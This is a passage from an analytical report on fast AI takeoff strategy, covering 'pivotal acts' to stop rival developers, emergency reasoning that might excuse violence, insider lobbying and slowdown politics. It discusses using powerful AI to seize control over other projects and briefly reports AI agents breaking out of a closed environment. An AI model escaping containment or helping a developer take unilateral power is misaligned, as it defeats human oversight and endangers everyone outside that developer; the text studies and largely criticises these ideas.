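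Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, uses "pivotal act" in a narrower sense, to mean an act that prevents other people from building an AI that destroys the world, and argues that survival requires one. He assumes that a serious mistake with a powerful enough AI would kill everyone, so developers must succeed on the first critical try. He argues that the leader can't solve the problem by holding back, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He expects that within two years of the leader being able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Building a weak, harmless AI wouldn't stop a careless competitor six months later. He concludes that the leader must use a powerful AI to stop the others while few or none of them have one as powerful.

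Yudkowsky sees no safer way for the first developer to stop every other project with AI. If an AI too weak to be dangerous could do it, he argues, people could probably do it already. An AI strong enough to do it could also kill everyone, and its developer could not practice, because other people would notice the failed attempts.

Expecting a fast takeoff makes the argument for stopping the other developers more persuasive, because in a slow takeoff several developers would probably have similar systems, and none could force the rest to stop. But a fast takeoff also makes stopping them more dangerous, because the first developer has to rely on an AI far more capable than any it has tested.

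Yudkowsky's usual example was to "burn all GPUs", using microscopic machines to find and destroy the world's AI chips. He did not advocate this, and thought such machines would be needlessly hard to align. He believed all known pivotal acts were too far outside acceptable opinion to propose, so he chose one he could honestly disown. The example illustrated roughly how much power a pivotal act would need. He also used it to test other people's alignment proposals, many of which clearly could not control an AI capable of burning all GPUs.

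MIRI (2017) had described a calmer version in a fundraising appeal. A project well ahead of its rivals would build an AGI with only the abilities it needed to end the "acute risk period", the time when AGI could cause an existential catastrophe. Humanity could then take its time deciding what future it wanted. The project would need tight security, closed research, trustworthy leaders and a commitment to the common good, and MIRI didn't think any existing project qualified.

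Some readers took this for MIRI's own plan to build AGI. A follow-up, *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, explained that it described the most likely way for things to go well. Trustworthy leadership meant that everyone in charge understood the danger and that managers would let technical staff delete the code or abandon the project.

How much risk a pivotal act is worth depends on what would happen without it. Yudkowsky thought catastrophe was nearly certain, so he would have accepted an AI that carried out the act with just under a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe without the act is 10 percent, and that a failed act would be equally bad, should refuse unless the AI is more than 90 percent likely to succeed.

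### What the intention does to a developer

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that planning a pivotal act, such as forcibly shutting down all other AGI projects, does harm long before anyone can carry it out. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that the first developer of safe AGI should do this. The developer might hack or threaten its competitors, send tiny robots to destroy their hardware, or turn the public against them with automated media campaigns.

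A developer with this plan faces problems from the hiring stage, because it needs employees who will accept a hostile stance toward the rest of the world, and other organizations will not want to work with them. Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, adds that the developer's own chief executive should find these employees alarming. People willing to break property laws and violate national borders for the greater good might also steal the company's AI and use it against the company.

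As the team grows, its members know one another less well, and a new employee who questions the plan may look disloyal. If the team does get a powerful AI, it will feel pressure to use the AI before competitors can defend themselves or shut the project down. The team would then have to decide in a hurry, and members with doubts might already have learned to keep quiet.

Rival companies are also likely to hear of the plan, because employees change jobs. They will fear losing any say over the future, and even being physically harmed if an attack on their hardware goes wrong. That gives them a stronger motive to finish first, perhaps to carry out a pivotal act of their own. In terms of the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the plan raises everyone's enmity toward the developer that holds it. A plan that ignores national borders would also alarm governments and their armed forces.

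These are predictions about a kind of organization that may not have existed. Critch himself said that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to hold this philosophy. The nearest evidence is that OpenAI's founders feared Hassabis even though DeepMind had announced no plan to stop other developers. Suspicion alone may therefore be enough to make a rival hurry.

Critch also argues that the first developer's duty to stop the other projects itself doesn't follow from the danger they pose. He agrees that AGI could cause extinction, and that somebody will probably build a dangerous one if the world lets other projects continue. But a company will probably have AI with other surprising abilities before it has AGI. It can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible, and they can then help to regulate AI. Critch even wants humanity to have ways of destroying AI hardware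 in an emergency, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but he doesn't want AGI developers to plan to build them.

### Many institutions instead of one

Critch calls his alternative a pivotal process. He imagines a far more secure internet, protected by a network of pulse emitters that shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. If one organization imposed this network on the world, that would be a pivotal act. But several states and companies could each design, build or install part of it, which would change the world piece by piece and cause less alarm. Critch expects that trying this would be safer and more practical than leaving everything to one developer, though he doesn't predict that they would succeed.

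In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He wrote that he had talked about burning GPUs "to be frank about these things being scary". Another commenter suspected that a rogue AI could hack any system complex enough to recognize it.

Yudkowsky is right that stopping dangerous AI everywhere would probably require force, but it matters who uses it. If governments seize illegal chips under a treaty, developers know the rules in advance and can challenge a seizure, whereas they can do neither if a competitor hacks them.

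Some defenders of pivotal acts reply that an act need not be unilateral. They would count an international moratorium if it lasted long enough, and they think narrow AI could help sustain one by improving computer security and the monitoring of chips. Arbital's entry treats a world government that closely monitors dangerous technology as a borderline case. If the definition is this broad, Critch and his opponents mostly disagree about who should authorize the act. But even if one state had approved them, enforcement tools far beyond what other governments had could still take most of the world by surprise.

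Other defenders doubt that lawful methods can work. Yudkowsky pointed to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make pathogens more contagious or deadly to study them. The world has not banned this research, even though people understand the danger of a plague and nobody stands to make a fortune from the work. AI would be harder to ban because its dangers are less obvious and companies earn billions from it.

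Events in 2026 give each side some support. After the attack on Hugging Face, company leaders and the American government began to address the danger, much as Critch would have hoped, but the White House Accord did not slow anyone down.

A pivotal act also has political problems. A team that destroyed the world's AI chips would make an enemy of every government. Its own government could arrest the team and seize the AI, while others rebuilt the chip factories. To prevent this, the team would need to hold off armies and monitor the whole world. An AI that could do that safely might be no easier to build than a fully aligned one. Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't know how to solve the political problem, although he thought it looked less impossible than alignment. He could imagine Hassabis making an emergency pact with Singapore, but a larger power would be tempted to take the AI from such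 a small state.

### If the takeoff really is fast

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, accepts that a pivotal act looks hostile and could provoke an attack on the developer planning it. But she thinks critics tend to assume a slow takeoff with many actors, and so compare their own proposals with a plan meant for a fast takeoff with a single winner. In that scenario, she would prefer the winner to be a trustworthy multinational project. She asks what a developer should do if nobody can set up such a project but the developer can build an aligned AI alone.

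Her answer is that the developer should make a set of promises, most importantly not to make anyone regret supporting the project or failing to oppose it. It would obey international law unless breaking it was absolutely necessary to prevent a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war. For example, it could sabotage a lab that was about to build a deadly AI, but only if persuasion had failed and the authorities would not act in time. It would also avoid upsetting the military balance between countries. One commenter noticed that these promises still allowed the developer to punish people who had not helped it. If two such projects were competing, bystanders who couldn't tell which would win would have no safe choice. Kosoy agreed that the developer should rule out threats.

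Kosoy's AI would have to find plans that respected all these commitments, which demands more of it than the few narrow tasks MIRI wanted its system to do. Once the developer was stronger than any court, nobody could force it to keep its word, so rivals would have reason to trust the promises only if they could inspect the AI beforehand.

Kosoy's objection weakens Critch's alternative more than it weakens his criticism. Persuading outsiders and passing laws can take years, so a pivotal process may never start if AI does nothing alarming until the last few months. But a developer's intention to stop the others does harm earlier, while developers are still closely matched and any of them might win. The prospect of a fast takeoff makes that harm worse, because rivals have more to fear from a plan that could succeed.

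A developer's plan to carry out a pivotal act could make its rivals more reckless, which could cancel the plan's benefit. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 80 percent if nobody carries out a pivotal act. One developer plans an act that would lower the risk to 50 percent, but it has only a 25 percent chance of winning the race. If the plan didn't affect anyone else, the overall risk would fall to 72.5 percent. But if fear of the plan raised the risk to 90 percent whenever a rival won, the overall risk would be 80 percent again. With a 50 percent chance of winning, the developer would still lower it to 70 percent. The plan therefore makes more sense for a clear leader, but several developers may each believe that they are in the lead.

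Critch's argument doesn't show that a developer should do nothing if it already has an aligned AI and sees a disaster coming that nobody else can prevent. But the developer would have to be right about both the alignment and the disaster. When a commenter asked Kosoy how anyone could know in advance that the takeoff would be fast and the act would work, she answered that the developer only needs to know that its AI is aligned. She expected that knowledge to come from detailed mathematical theory, confirmed by experiments. Nobody has produced such a theory yet.

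### Announcing the plan or hiding it

A developer planning a pivotal act must also decide whether to disclose the plan. If it does, its own government could take it over before it is ready to act, or foreign states could sabotage it, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to do to any bid for dominance. In a fast takeoff, these governments would have reason to move early, because they might not get another chance.

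If the developer keeps the plan secret, it could still leak, because employees leave and some would feel obliged to warn the public. Once people learned of the plan, they would doubt the developer's other assurances, including true ones about safety. Secrecy would also prevent outsiders from pointing out mistakes in the plan.

Developers with no such plan would also be suspected of having one, because a denial proves little. One supporter of pivotal acts said that a smart company leader considering one would not talk about it openly. Critch complained that people at events joked about a lab melting the world's chip factories, and he feared outsiders would not realize they were exaggerating.

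Governments can avoid much of this problem by agreeing openly on who may shut down a dangerous project and on what grounds. A country that rejects the agreement may still resist it, but it won't discover that a private company has been preparing to disable its computers.

### MIRI's turn to an international halt

MIRI now campaigns for an agreement of this kind. According to MIRI (2025), it focused until about 2022 mainly on technical research into building superhuman AI without a catastrophe. It no longer expects anyone to solve the alignment problem before companies build such an AI. After ChatGPT's release, more policymakers began to discuss extinction risk, and MIRI changed its strategy in 2023 because it thought governments had become more likely to act. By 2024 it was trying to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

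*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, had already used about 4 × 10²⁴. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of advanced AI chip, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. In 2025, 16 of these chips cost about $500,000. The treaty would also restrict research that brought superintelligence closer or made violations harder to detect.

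MIRI's reasoning has changed less than its plan. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that restraint by the most powerful developers would only delay disaster unless hardware and software progress both halted worldwide. The treaty is meant to bring about that halt. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause with China, without global enforcement, might gain a couple of years.

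Under the treaty, members could also impose sanctions and, if necessary, use force to disrupt a project that was building superintelligence. Since governments would make this decision under published rules, the treaty avoids most of Critch's objections to having a company do it. But enforcing the treaty against a powerful state that refused to comply could start a war.

Such a treaty could work even if the takeoff would otherwise be fast, because it aims to stop development before AI can automate AI research. It would have to take effect soon, since developers are already automating a growing share of that work. Scher and colleagues thought that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that further advances in AI could weaken it. They also admitted that the political will did not exist.

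Supporters of the treaty accept several drawbacks, including losing the American lead and some useful AI, and creating some new openings for authoritarian rule. Critics add that the treaty lacks a good way to end the halt, because it would slow some of the safety research that might make it safe to resume development.

MIRI kept promoting the treaty in 2026, and in May it made the case to general readers (MIRI, 2026). In June, *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (MIRI, 2026) repeated the MIRI team's finding that, of four possible courses, only a halt avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. It also reported that MIRI had published a newspaper article urging the American government to lead the effort. In October, MIRI updated a memo collecting Chinese statements in favor of international cooperation on AI. Such statements commit China to very little, and by December neither the American nor the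 Chinese government had accepted a limit on development.

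## How does belief in an imminent takeoff change what people think is permitted?

Someone who expects a takeoff within months, and sees no government preventing it, may conclude that the situation is too urgent and grave for normal rules and procedures to apply. People can use this emergency framing to defend secrecy, racing or a pivotal act, and at the extreme to excuse violence.

### Large stakes and a short deadline

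Suppose someone is considering a drastic, illegal step that would kill 1,000 people. About 8.3 billion people are alive. If AI might kill them all, the step on average saves more lives than it takes, provided it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 8.3 million. Nobody can measure a change that small, so a person who wants to act can always assume the step achieves it.

But the step could also backfire, by discrediting the people who call for caution or by making a rival hurry. Say that it lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point if it helps and raises it by one point if it backfires. One percent of 8.3 billion is 83 million, so the expected number of lives saved, before subtracting the 1,000, is

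83 million × (chance that it helps − chance that it backfires)

| Chance that it helps | Chance that it backfires | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | About 4.1 million lives saved |
| 10% | 9% | About 830,000 lives saved |
| 10% | 11% | About 830,000 lives lost |

Changing one of the two probability estimates by two percentage points turns a large expected gain into an equally large expected loss, and these are the numbers the planner knows least about. Higher stakes don't make up for this uncertainty, because they multiply the losses as much as the gains.

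A short deadline also makes the alternatives look worthless. Suppose a lawful campaign for regulation would lower the risk by two points if it had time to succeed, and the drastic step would ruin the campaign. In the second row of the table, the drastic step lowers the risk by only 0.01 points on average, so the campaign is the better choice if there is more than a 0.5 percent chance that it has enough time. Only someone who is almost certain that the campaign has too little time should prefer the drastic step, and forecasts of takeoff disagree far too much to justify that certainty.

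### Is it a supreme emergency?

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that a government may deliberately kill civilians to avoid defeat only in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Winston Churchill. The danger must be imminent and far worse than an ordinary defeat, and the government must have no other way to prevent it.

Walzer's main example is the British bombing of German cities. He thought it might have been defensible early in the war, when Britain stood nearly alone against the Nazis and had no other way to strike Germany. That excuse no longer applied once the Soviet Union and the United States were fighting too, but the bombing continued and grew. Most of the German civilians it killed died after the emergency had passed.

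The British also overestimated what the bombers could do. In August 1941 a government study, the Butt Report, found that only about a third of the crews who claimed to have attacked their targets had come within five miles of them. The government was desperate and had strong reasons to believe in its only weapon. A developer with one drastic plan may overestimate that plan in the same way.

Human extinction would easily be grave enough, if it is a real prospect. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, who considers it the most likely outcome. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that a scientific claim must be open to disproof. Eric Xing, a computer scientist who also has a doctorate in microbiology, doubts one proposed route, a deadly virus created by AI, because a single mistake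 in the long laboratory process could ruin the result. Xing's objection leaves other routes open. Khlaaf's is harder to answer for extinction itself, but researchers can test narrower claims, such as whether AI agents can break out of a closed environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

It is harder to call the danger imminent. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI*. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent. Amodei's warning about the next 6 to 12 months concerned a swarm of agents taking over the internet, which would be a disaster but not the end of humanity. Britain in the summer of 1940 expected an invasion within weeks, but these forecasts of extinction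 span years, and a legislature can do a good deal in a year or two.

In a fast takeoff, unlike in Walzer's example, the danger may not be plainly imminent until the takeoff has begun, when no remedy may work. Defenders of drastic action can therefore argue that the test should be whether the last chance to act is about to pass. Advocates of preventive war make the same argument for attacking a rival before it grows too strong. But a "last chance" test permits far more than Walzer's, because anyone who forecasts a danger can claim that today is the last chance to stop it.

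Lawful remedies also remain, such as the open letter from AI companies' employees in July and the later pauses in training. People who have failed to persuade a government within a few weeks have not exhausted these remedies, though a defender of drastic action can point out that politicians had done little. President Trump called the alarm a "hoax", according to Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026), and Congress had made little progress.

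Walzer's exception also applies only to political leaders acting for a whole community. He did not think private individuals could use it to justify attacking innocent people to save themselves. A company's chief executive or a lone activist would therefore need a further argument to claim it.

### Calling AI an existential threat

Walzer's conditions help someone decide whether an emergency exists, and political scientists have also studied what happens when someone declares one. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde call this process "securitization". A speaker with some authority presents a threat to the survival of something people value, such as a nation, and claims that protecting it requires extraordinary measures. If the audience accepts this, the issue moves out of normal politics, where people bargain and follow procedures,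 and leaders gain permission to break rules. Buzan and his co-authors generally saw this as a failure to handle the issue by ordinary means. The threat may still be real, since the theory concerns the effect of declaring a threat rather than whether it exists.

By this definition, warning that AI could kill everyone is not enough to securitize it. Coxon's posts had received more than 170 million views by 14 September, but people mostly responded by demanding regulation and agreements between companies, as Amodei did. They wanted normal politics to move faster. AFP's *Ex-Google worker adds to AI alarm* (2026) reports that Bilal Chughtai, who had left Google DeepMind in July, wrote that "we might be running out of time" and had joined a nonprofit that trains people to work on AI. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called such language irresponsible and unscientific.

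American officials have come closer to exceptional measures because of a different threat, that China will build powerful AI first. The congressional commission that recommended a race to AGI in 2024 wanted the project to have priority in the defense supply chain. Trump opposed a slowdown for the same reason. An official who believes in a fast takeoff might mainly fear either China or the AI itself, and the two fears support opposite policies.

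Governments could place special controls on a few things, such as AI that controls weapons or the release of weights that anyone could use to make a pathogen, instead of treating all AI progress as one security threat. Medical software and ordinary research would then stay under normal rules, and rival countries would have less reason to see every new model as a hostile act.

### Why a rule should hold when an exception looks best

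Some of the sharpest critics of emergency reasoning are worried about AI. Yudkowsky wrote in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) that people run on "corrupted hardware". He argued that humans evolved a tendency to believe sincerely that they should take power for everyone's good, because taking power helped their ancestors have more children. Since the belief feels the same whether it is true or false, it is poor evidence that seizing power would do good. He concluded that people should follow firm rules against murder and against cheating to gain power, even when breaking them would benefit the group. He warned that if a rule forbade only actions that *seem* beneficial, people would answer that their own actions really were beneficial.

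A calculation shows why people should be suspicious of the exception. Suppose that one in a hundred of the rule-breaking plans people consider would help, and the rest would do harm. A planner recognizes 90 percent of the good plans but also mistakes 20 percent of the harmful ones for good. Out of 1,000 plans, the planner approves 9 good ones and 198 harmful ones, so an approved plan has only about a 4 percent chance of being good. The rule matters only when a plan looks good, since people would reject the others anyway, and in this example most of the plans that look good are harmful.

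The result depends on how rare good exceptions are. If one plan in ten would help, the chance rises to a third. Yudkowsky also thought that refusing to consider a case in which killing one person would certainly save five would be evading the question. He still justified the rule by its consequences, and would not have applied it to a well-designed AI that lacked the human bias. But people would train and instruct such an AI, and their bias could affect what they asked it to do. His later argument that survival requires a pivotal act is hard to reconcile with a rule against seizing power, especially if a private company performs the act.

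In *Integrity for consequentialists*, Paul Christiano (2016) approached the problem through trust. He proposed weighing each action as though choosing it made everyone know that you were the kind of person who would choose it. If you are considering breaking a promise, you weigh the consequences of the other person having known beforehand that you would break it. A developer considering secretly disabling its rivals' computers would have to weigh everything those rivals, its own staff and its government would have done had they expected it.

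A low chance of getting caught may do little to reduce the expected damage to trust. Christiano compares a 50 percent chance of detection with a 5 percent chance. At 5 percent, people have a tenth as many examples of behavior, so each one they discover may influence their opinion about ten times as much. The expected damage is then about the same in both cases (0.5 × 1 = 0.05 × 10). This argument is weaker if a takeoff would soon put the developer beyond anyone's reach, because the developer would no longer need their trust. But other people can foresee that and would trust such a developer less from the beginning.

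Christiano wrote that he would sometimes lie to protect information, and he treated a promise as a strong reason that the benefits of breaking it could still outweigh. Six years later, he still broadly endorsed the post, but he had become more sympathetic to moral norms for their own sake. He thought some of his earlier attempts to justify them by their results had involved motivated reasoning. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* (2022) goes further by recommending real limits on what one is willing to do. We trust a person who hates lying more than one who avoids it to protect a reputation, and we may be just as wary of someone who values integrity only for its benefits.

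In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022), Holden Karnofsky worried that a person who maximizes one thing will sacrifice everything else to it. That is a terrible idea unless they are sure they have chosen the right thing, and he thought effective altruists were far from sure. Someone who tries only to maximize the chance of surviving a takeoff will value honesty, law and other people's consent just to the extent that they improve that chance. Karnofsky recommended moderation and respect for several values, which limits the damage if one of the planner's beliefs is false.

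### An attack in San Francisco

Prosecutors allege that on 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Police found a document on him that called for killing AI executives and investors, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026), citing the federal complaint, reports that the document also discussed AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction".

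California prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, and federal prosecutors brought explosives and firearms charges. He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder in May, according to the Associated Press's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). His lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). She had earlier called the case "a property crime at best", as Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reports.

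The case is weak evidence about belief in a takeoff. The quoted phrase concerns extinction rather than the speed of AI progress, and illness may explain the alleged crime better than any argument could. One man's alleged crime is also not evidence about the many people who share the fear and campaign peacefully. Killing an executive would not stop AI development, because the company would still have its researchers and chips, and its competitors would continue. It would probably also make officials less willing to listen to anyone with similar concerns.

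In November 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors after an alleged threat from someone previously associated with Stop AI, a protest group. Stop AI disavowed his actions and said it had expelled him and informed the police. The group could do this without first settling how likely an AI catastrophe was, which is one practical advantage of a firm rule against violence.

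### Lawful emergencies

People can die when officials hesitate to declare a real emergency. Ebola had been spreading in West Africa for months when the World Health Organization declared an international emergency in August 2014. An independent panel later criticized the delay. More than 11,000 people died in the epidemic, though nobody can say how many an earlier declaration would have saved. If AI developers have good evidence of a catastrophe, calm language could mislead the public as badly as exaggeration.

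Urgent action often needs no exception to the rules. OpenAI could legally pause training its models, because no law requires a company to continue. Coxon and Chughtai could warn the public in strong terms, as any citizen may. Existing law may also apply to reckless developers. Kayyem (2026), a former homeland security official, wrote that human destruction seemed "imminent and unstoppable", yet she proposed criminal punishment for those responsible. However, prosecution usually follows harm, so it would be a poor defense against a disaster that destroyed the courts.

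Democracies also give their governments emergency powers. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets states suspend some rights in an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation. They may go only as far as the situation strictly requires and must inform other states. Even then, they may not torture anyone or arbitrarily deprive people of life. An AI law could follow this pattern by letting a named official halt a training run for 30 days on specified evidence of danger. The order could be appealed to a court immediately, and any extension would require a vote of the legislature.

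A developer that claims the right to do whatever is necessary until the danger has passed accepts none of these limits. It decides for itself whether there is an emergency, what measures the emergency justifies and when it ends. The danger from AI might never clearly pass, so the exception could become permanent.

A time limit does not always keep emergency powers temporary. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency in the United States ends after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can vote to end it sooner, but the president can veto that decision. Presidents have kept renewing the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. An AI emergency law would better limit those who use it if every extension required a new vote and new evidence.

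## Do closed-door strategies cost AI safety the trust it needs?

People who follow an insider strategy try to make AI safer by privately influencing companies and officials instead of arguing in public. This can be lawful, and it appeals to people who expect a fast takeoff because they can persuade a few officials sooner than a whole country. But if a takeoff began, they would need the public to believe their warnings at once, and they would have no time to win back any trust they had lost.

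### Gathering power for a good cause

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence inside governments and companies, prefers to hire people who share its concerns, and tries to prevent the release of research and model weights. Every advocacy group does some of this, but Ngo thought the AI safety community did more than most, partly because many of its members believe the rest of the world won't act until it is too late.

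His second claim is that people resist those who gather power. Outsiders can't check a stated motive, and someone who wants power for selfish reasons will also offer good arguments, so outsiders tend to judge a proposal by who would gain power from it. Ngo saw this reaction in the criticism of billionaire funders and in the rise of an "accelerationist" movement that defends open-source AI. His third claim is that both tendencies will intensify as AI becomes more important. AI's early followers will have more chances to gain power, but people who are much better at power struggles will also join in.

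Ngo recommended working on legitimacy by informing the public and creating ways to stop power from becoming too concentrated. He also thought decision-makers' broad competence mattered more than whether they already worried about AI, because competent people would become concerned as the evidence grew. He later warned that people who believe it is their job to "ensure" that AI goes well try to control anyone who might spoil their plan, and when that backfires they become more worried and seek still more control.

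The advice about competence suits a slow takeoff better than a fast one. A capable official who has never thought about AI can learn a lot in five years, but perhaps not enough in two months. Legitimacy may matter more in a fast takeoff, because officials who must act within days can't first persuade the public that they deserve to be obeyed.

Several readers objected to Ngo's choice of target. OpenAI was trying to build the most powerful technology in history, and one reader argued that much of what Ngo called power-seeking was people trying to stop him and his colleagues. Ngo answered that the public already expects companies to seek power. That explains his focus, but OpenAI would also benefit if its critics became less forceful, so readers had reason to examine his advice carefully.

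Another reader doubted that AI safety groups seek power more than the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society. Ngo offered features that he thought set the community apart, but no measurements. Others denied that it was a single community, since some of its organizations strongly oppose one another. Ngo compared them to Episcopalians and Baptists, whose differences matter far more to them than to a non-Christian. If outsiders see one group, an organization that lobbies secretly can damage the reputation of others that had no part in it.

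A later review of the post argued that Ngo's advice hardly mattered, because American politics polarizes any issue that voters care about. Events in 2026 only partly support this. President Trump dismissed the alarm about AI, but Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" in the same week that Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on a bill to pause development.

### Funded staff in Washington

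In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, was using a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service to pay the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Horizon fellows worked for three senators leading the Senate's efforts on AI legislation. A fourth senator, who wanted to require licenses for advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

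Open Philanthropy had ties to the companies that such laws would govern. It had earlier given OpenAI a grant, one of its officers sat on Anthropic's board, and its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. The AI researcher Deborah Raji feared that licensing would entrench the leading companies. Open Philanthropy replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden those companies most, and Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy. Anthropic's Jack Clark had opposed licensing that June because it looked like "picking winners", which doesn't fit the idea of a network pursuing one plan.

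The fellowship was less secret than the coverage suggested. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked on AI policy at the White House, told Politico that "it's all kind of hidden", and Fortune (2023) described the funder as "covertly wielding influence". Yet Open Philanthropy (2022) had listed the $2,869,940 grant for the first group of fellows on its website. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* gives the program's purpose and links to a public call for applications. Horizon's website also showed where fellows worked.

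Open Philanthropy would not tell Politico how much it had spent on the fellows since the first grant, and Horizon did not answer when asked what share of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. A researcher at RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, wrote that he had shared a licensing plan with about 40 congressional staff. He asked the recipients of his email not to post the plan on the public internet. RAND said he asked this because the plan wasn't final.

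Only people who already know where to look will find a grant listing. A voter who learns from a newspaper that an outside group pays an aide working on AI law may suspect a plot, even if the group published the payment a year earlier. David Skaggs, a former board chair of the congressional ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. Horizon's defenders could reasonably reply that Congress lacked technical staff and that other organizations ran similar programs. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies helped pay for one of those programs. Their funding makes the practice look more common, though not much more independent.

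### The fight over SB 1047

Suspicion can also grow when the debate is public. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to adopt safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train and to be able to shut those models down. The legislature held hearings, amended the bill and passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

Opponents questioned the motives of the bill's supporters. The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, and the center had received a $5.2 million grant from Open Philanthropy. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded a company that tests AI systems, and he gave up his stake after critics said he could profit from the law.

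Ngo blamed safety advocates for some of the hostility. He thought their attacks on open-source AI had helped turn the accelerationists from anonymous internet accounts into a political force, and he had met libertarians who moved toward the accelerationists out of shared opposition to SB 1047. Another reader expected a clash no matter how polite the advocates were, because the accelerationists want the fastest possible progress. Many opponents also had money at stake. The case shows that public debate is not enough to gain trust, but given these other explanations, it doesn't show that private influence caused the backlash.

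Supporters made progress by continuing to argue in public. Newsom appointed a panel of experts, which published its findings, and a year after his veto he signed the narrower SB 53. A year would be much too long during a two-month takeoff, but it was short enough for a law passed in advance.

### Who gains from a slowdown?

When AI companies' leaders called for a slower pace in 2026, critics accused them of trying to protect their lead. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) quotes Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, who said a privately coordinated slowdown would "lock in the advantage" of the few labs with the most computing power and money. Alvaro Bedoya, a former Federal Trade Commission member, warned that smaller rivals might have to sell themselves or close. Four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the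 companies had illegally agreed to slow down.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* also criticizes the proposed evaluators. It claims that METR, which now evaluates Anthropic from inside the company, receives some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Because of these ties, people outside a small professional circle may doubt an evaluator that insiders consider independent, even though the ties would not show that METR's findings were wrong.

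The charge of protecting incumbents predates the September calls. In a July interview, the investor Ben Horowitz discussed efforts to restrict open models and the danger that a few labs would dominate the field (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, *Ben Horowitz*, 2026). Some employees of AI companies had just asked the government to help pace development. According to The AI Daily Brief, critics of their letter asked why an industry needed Washington to stop work that it could stop itself. Some people also suspect that companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful. The writer Cory Doctorow took a cynical view of the AI safety movement in a book published that June.

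Whether a slowdown protects the leading AI developers depends on who has to slow down. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which builds open-source AI, told WKAR that its model was about six months behind the best. A complete freeze would preserve that gap. If everyone moved at half speed, his institute would need a year instead of six months to reach the leaders' present level, and the leaders would still be ahead by then. But if only the leaders slowed to half speed, his institute would catch up with them in a year.

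Amodei has said that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies, according to Fortune (2026). According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the company's policy framework would cover developers of very large models only if they have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These thresholds protect small companies from the cost of compliance. But a growing competitor would become subject to the same rules just as it began to threaten the leaders, so the thresholds don't fully answer Bellamy.

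The critics have interests too. Cohere and Perplexity, another company that criticized the slowdown, would gain if only the leading AI companies had to slow down. Horowitz's firm invests in technology companies, and he and his partner also wanted private access to power. Masnick (2026), in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, recalls how offended they were that President Biden would not meet them. A rule that helps its supporters may still reduce the risk, so the motives on either side don't settle whether a slowdown is wise.

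### The bill that leaked

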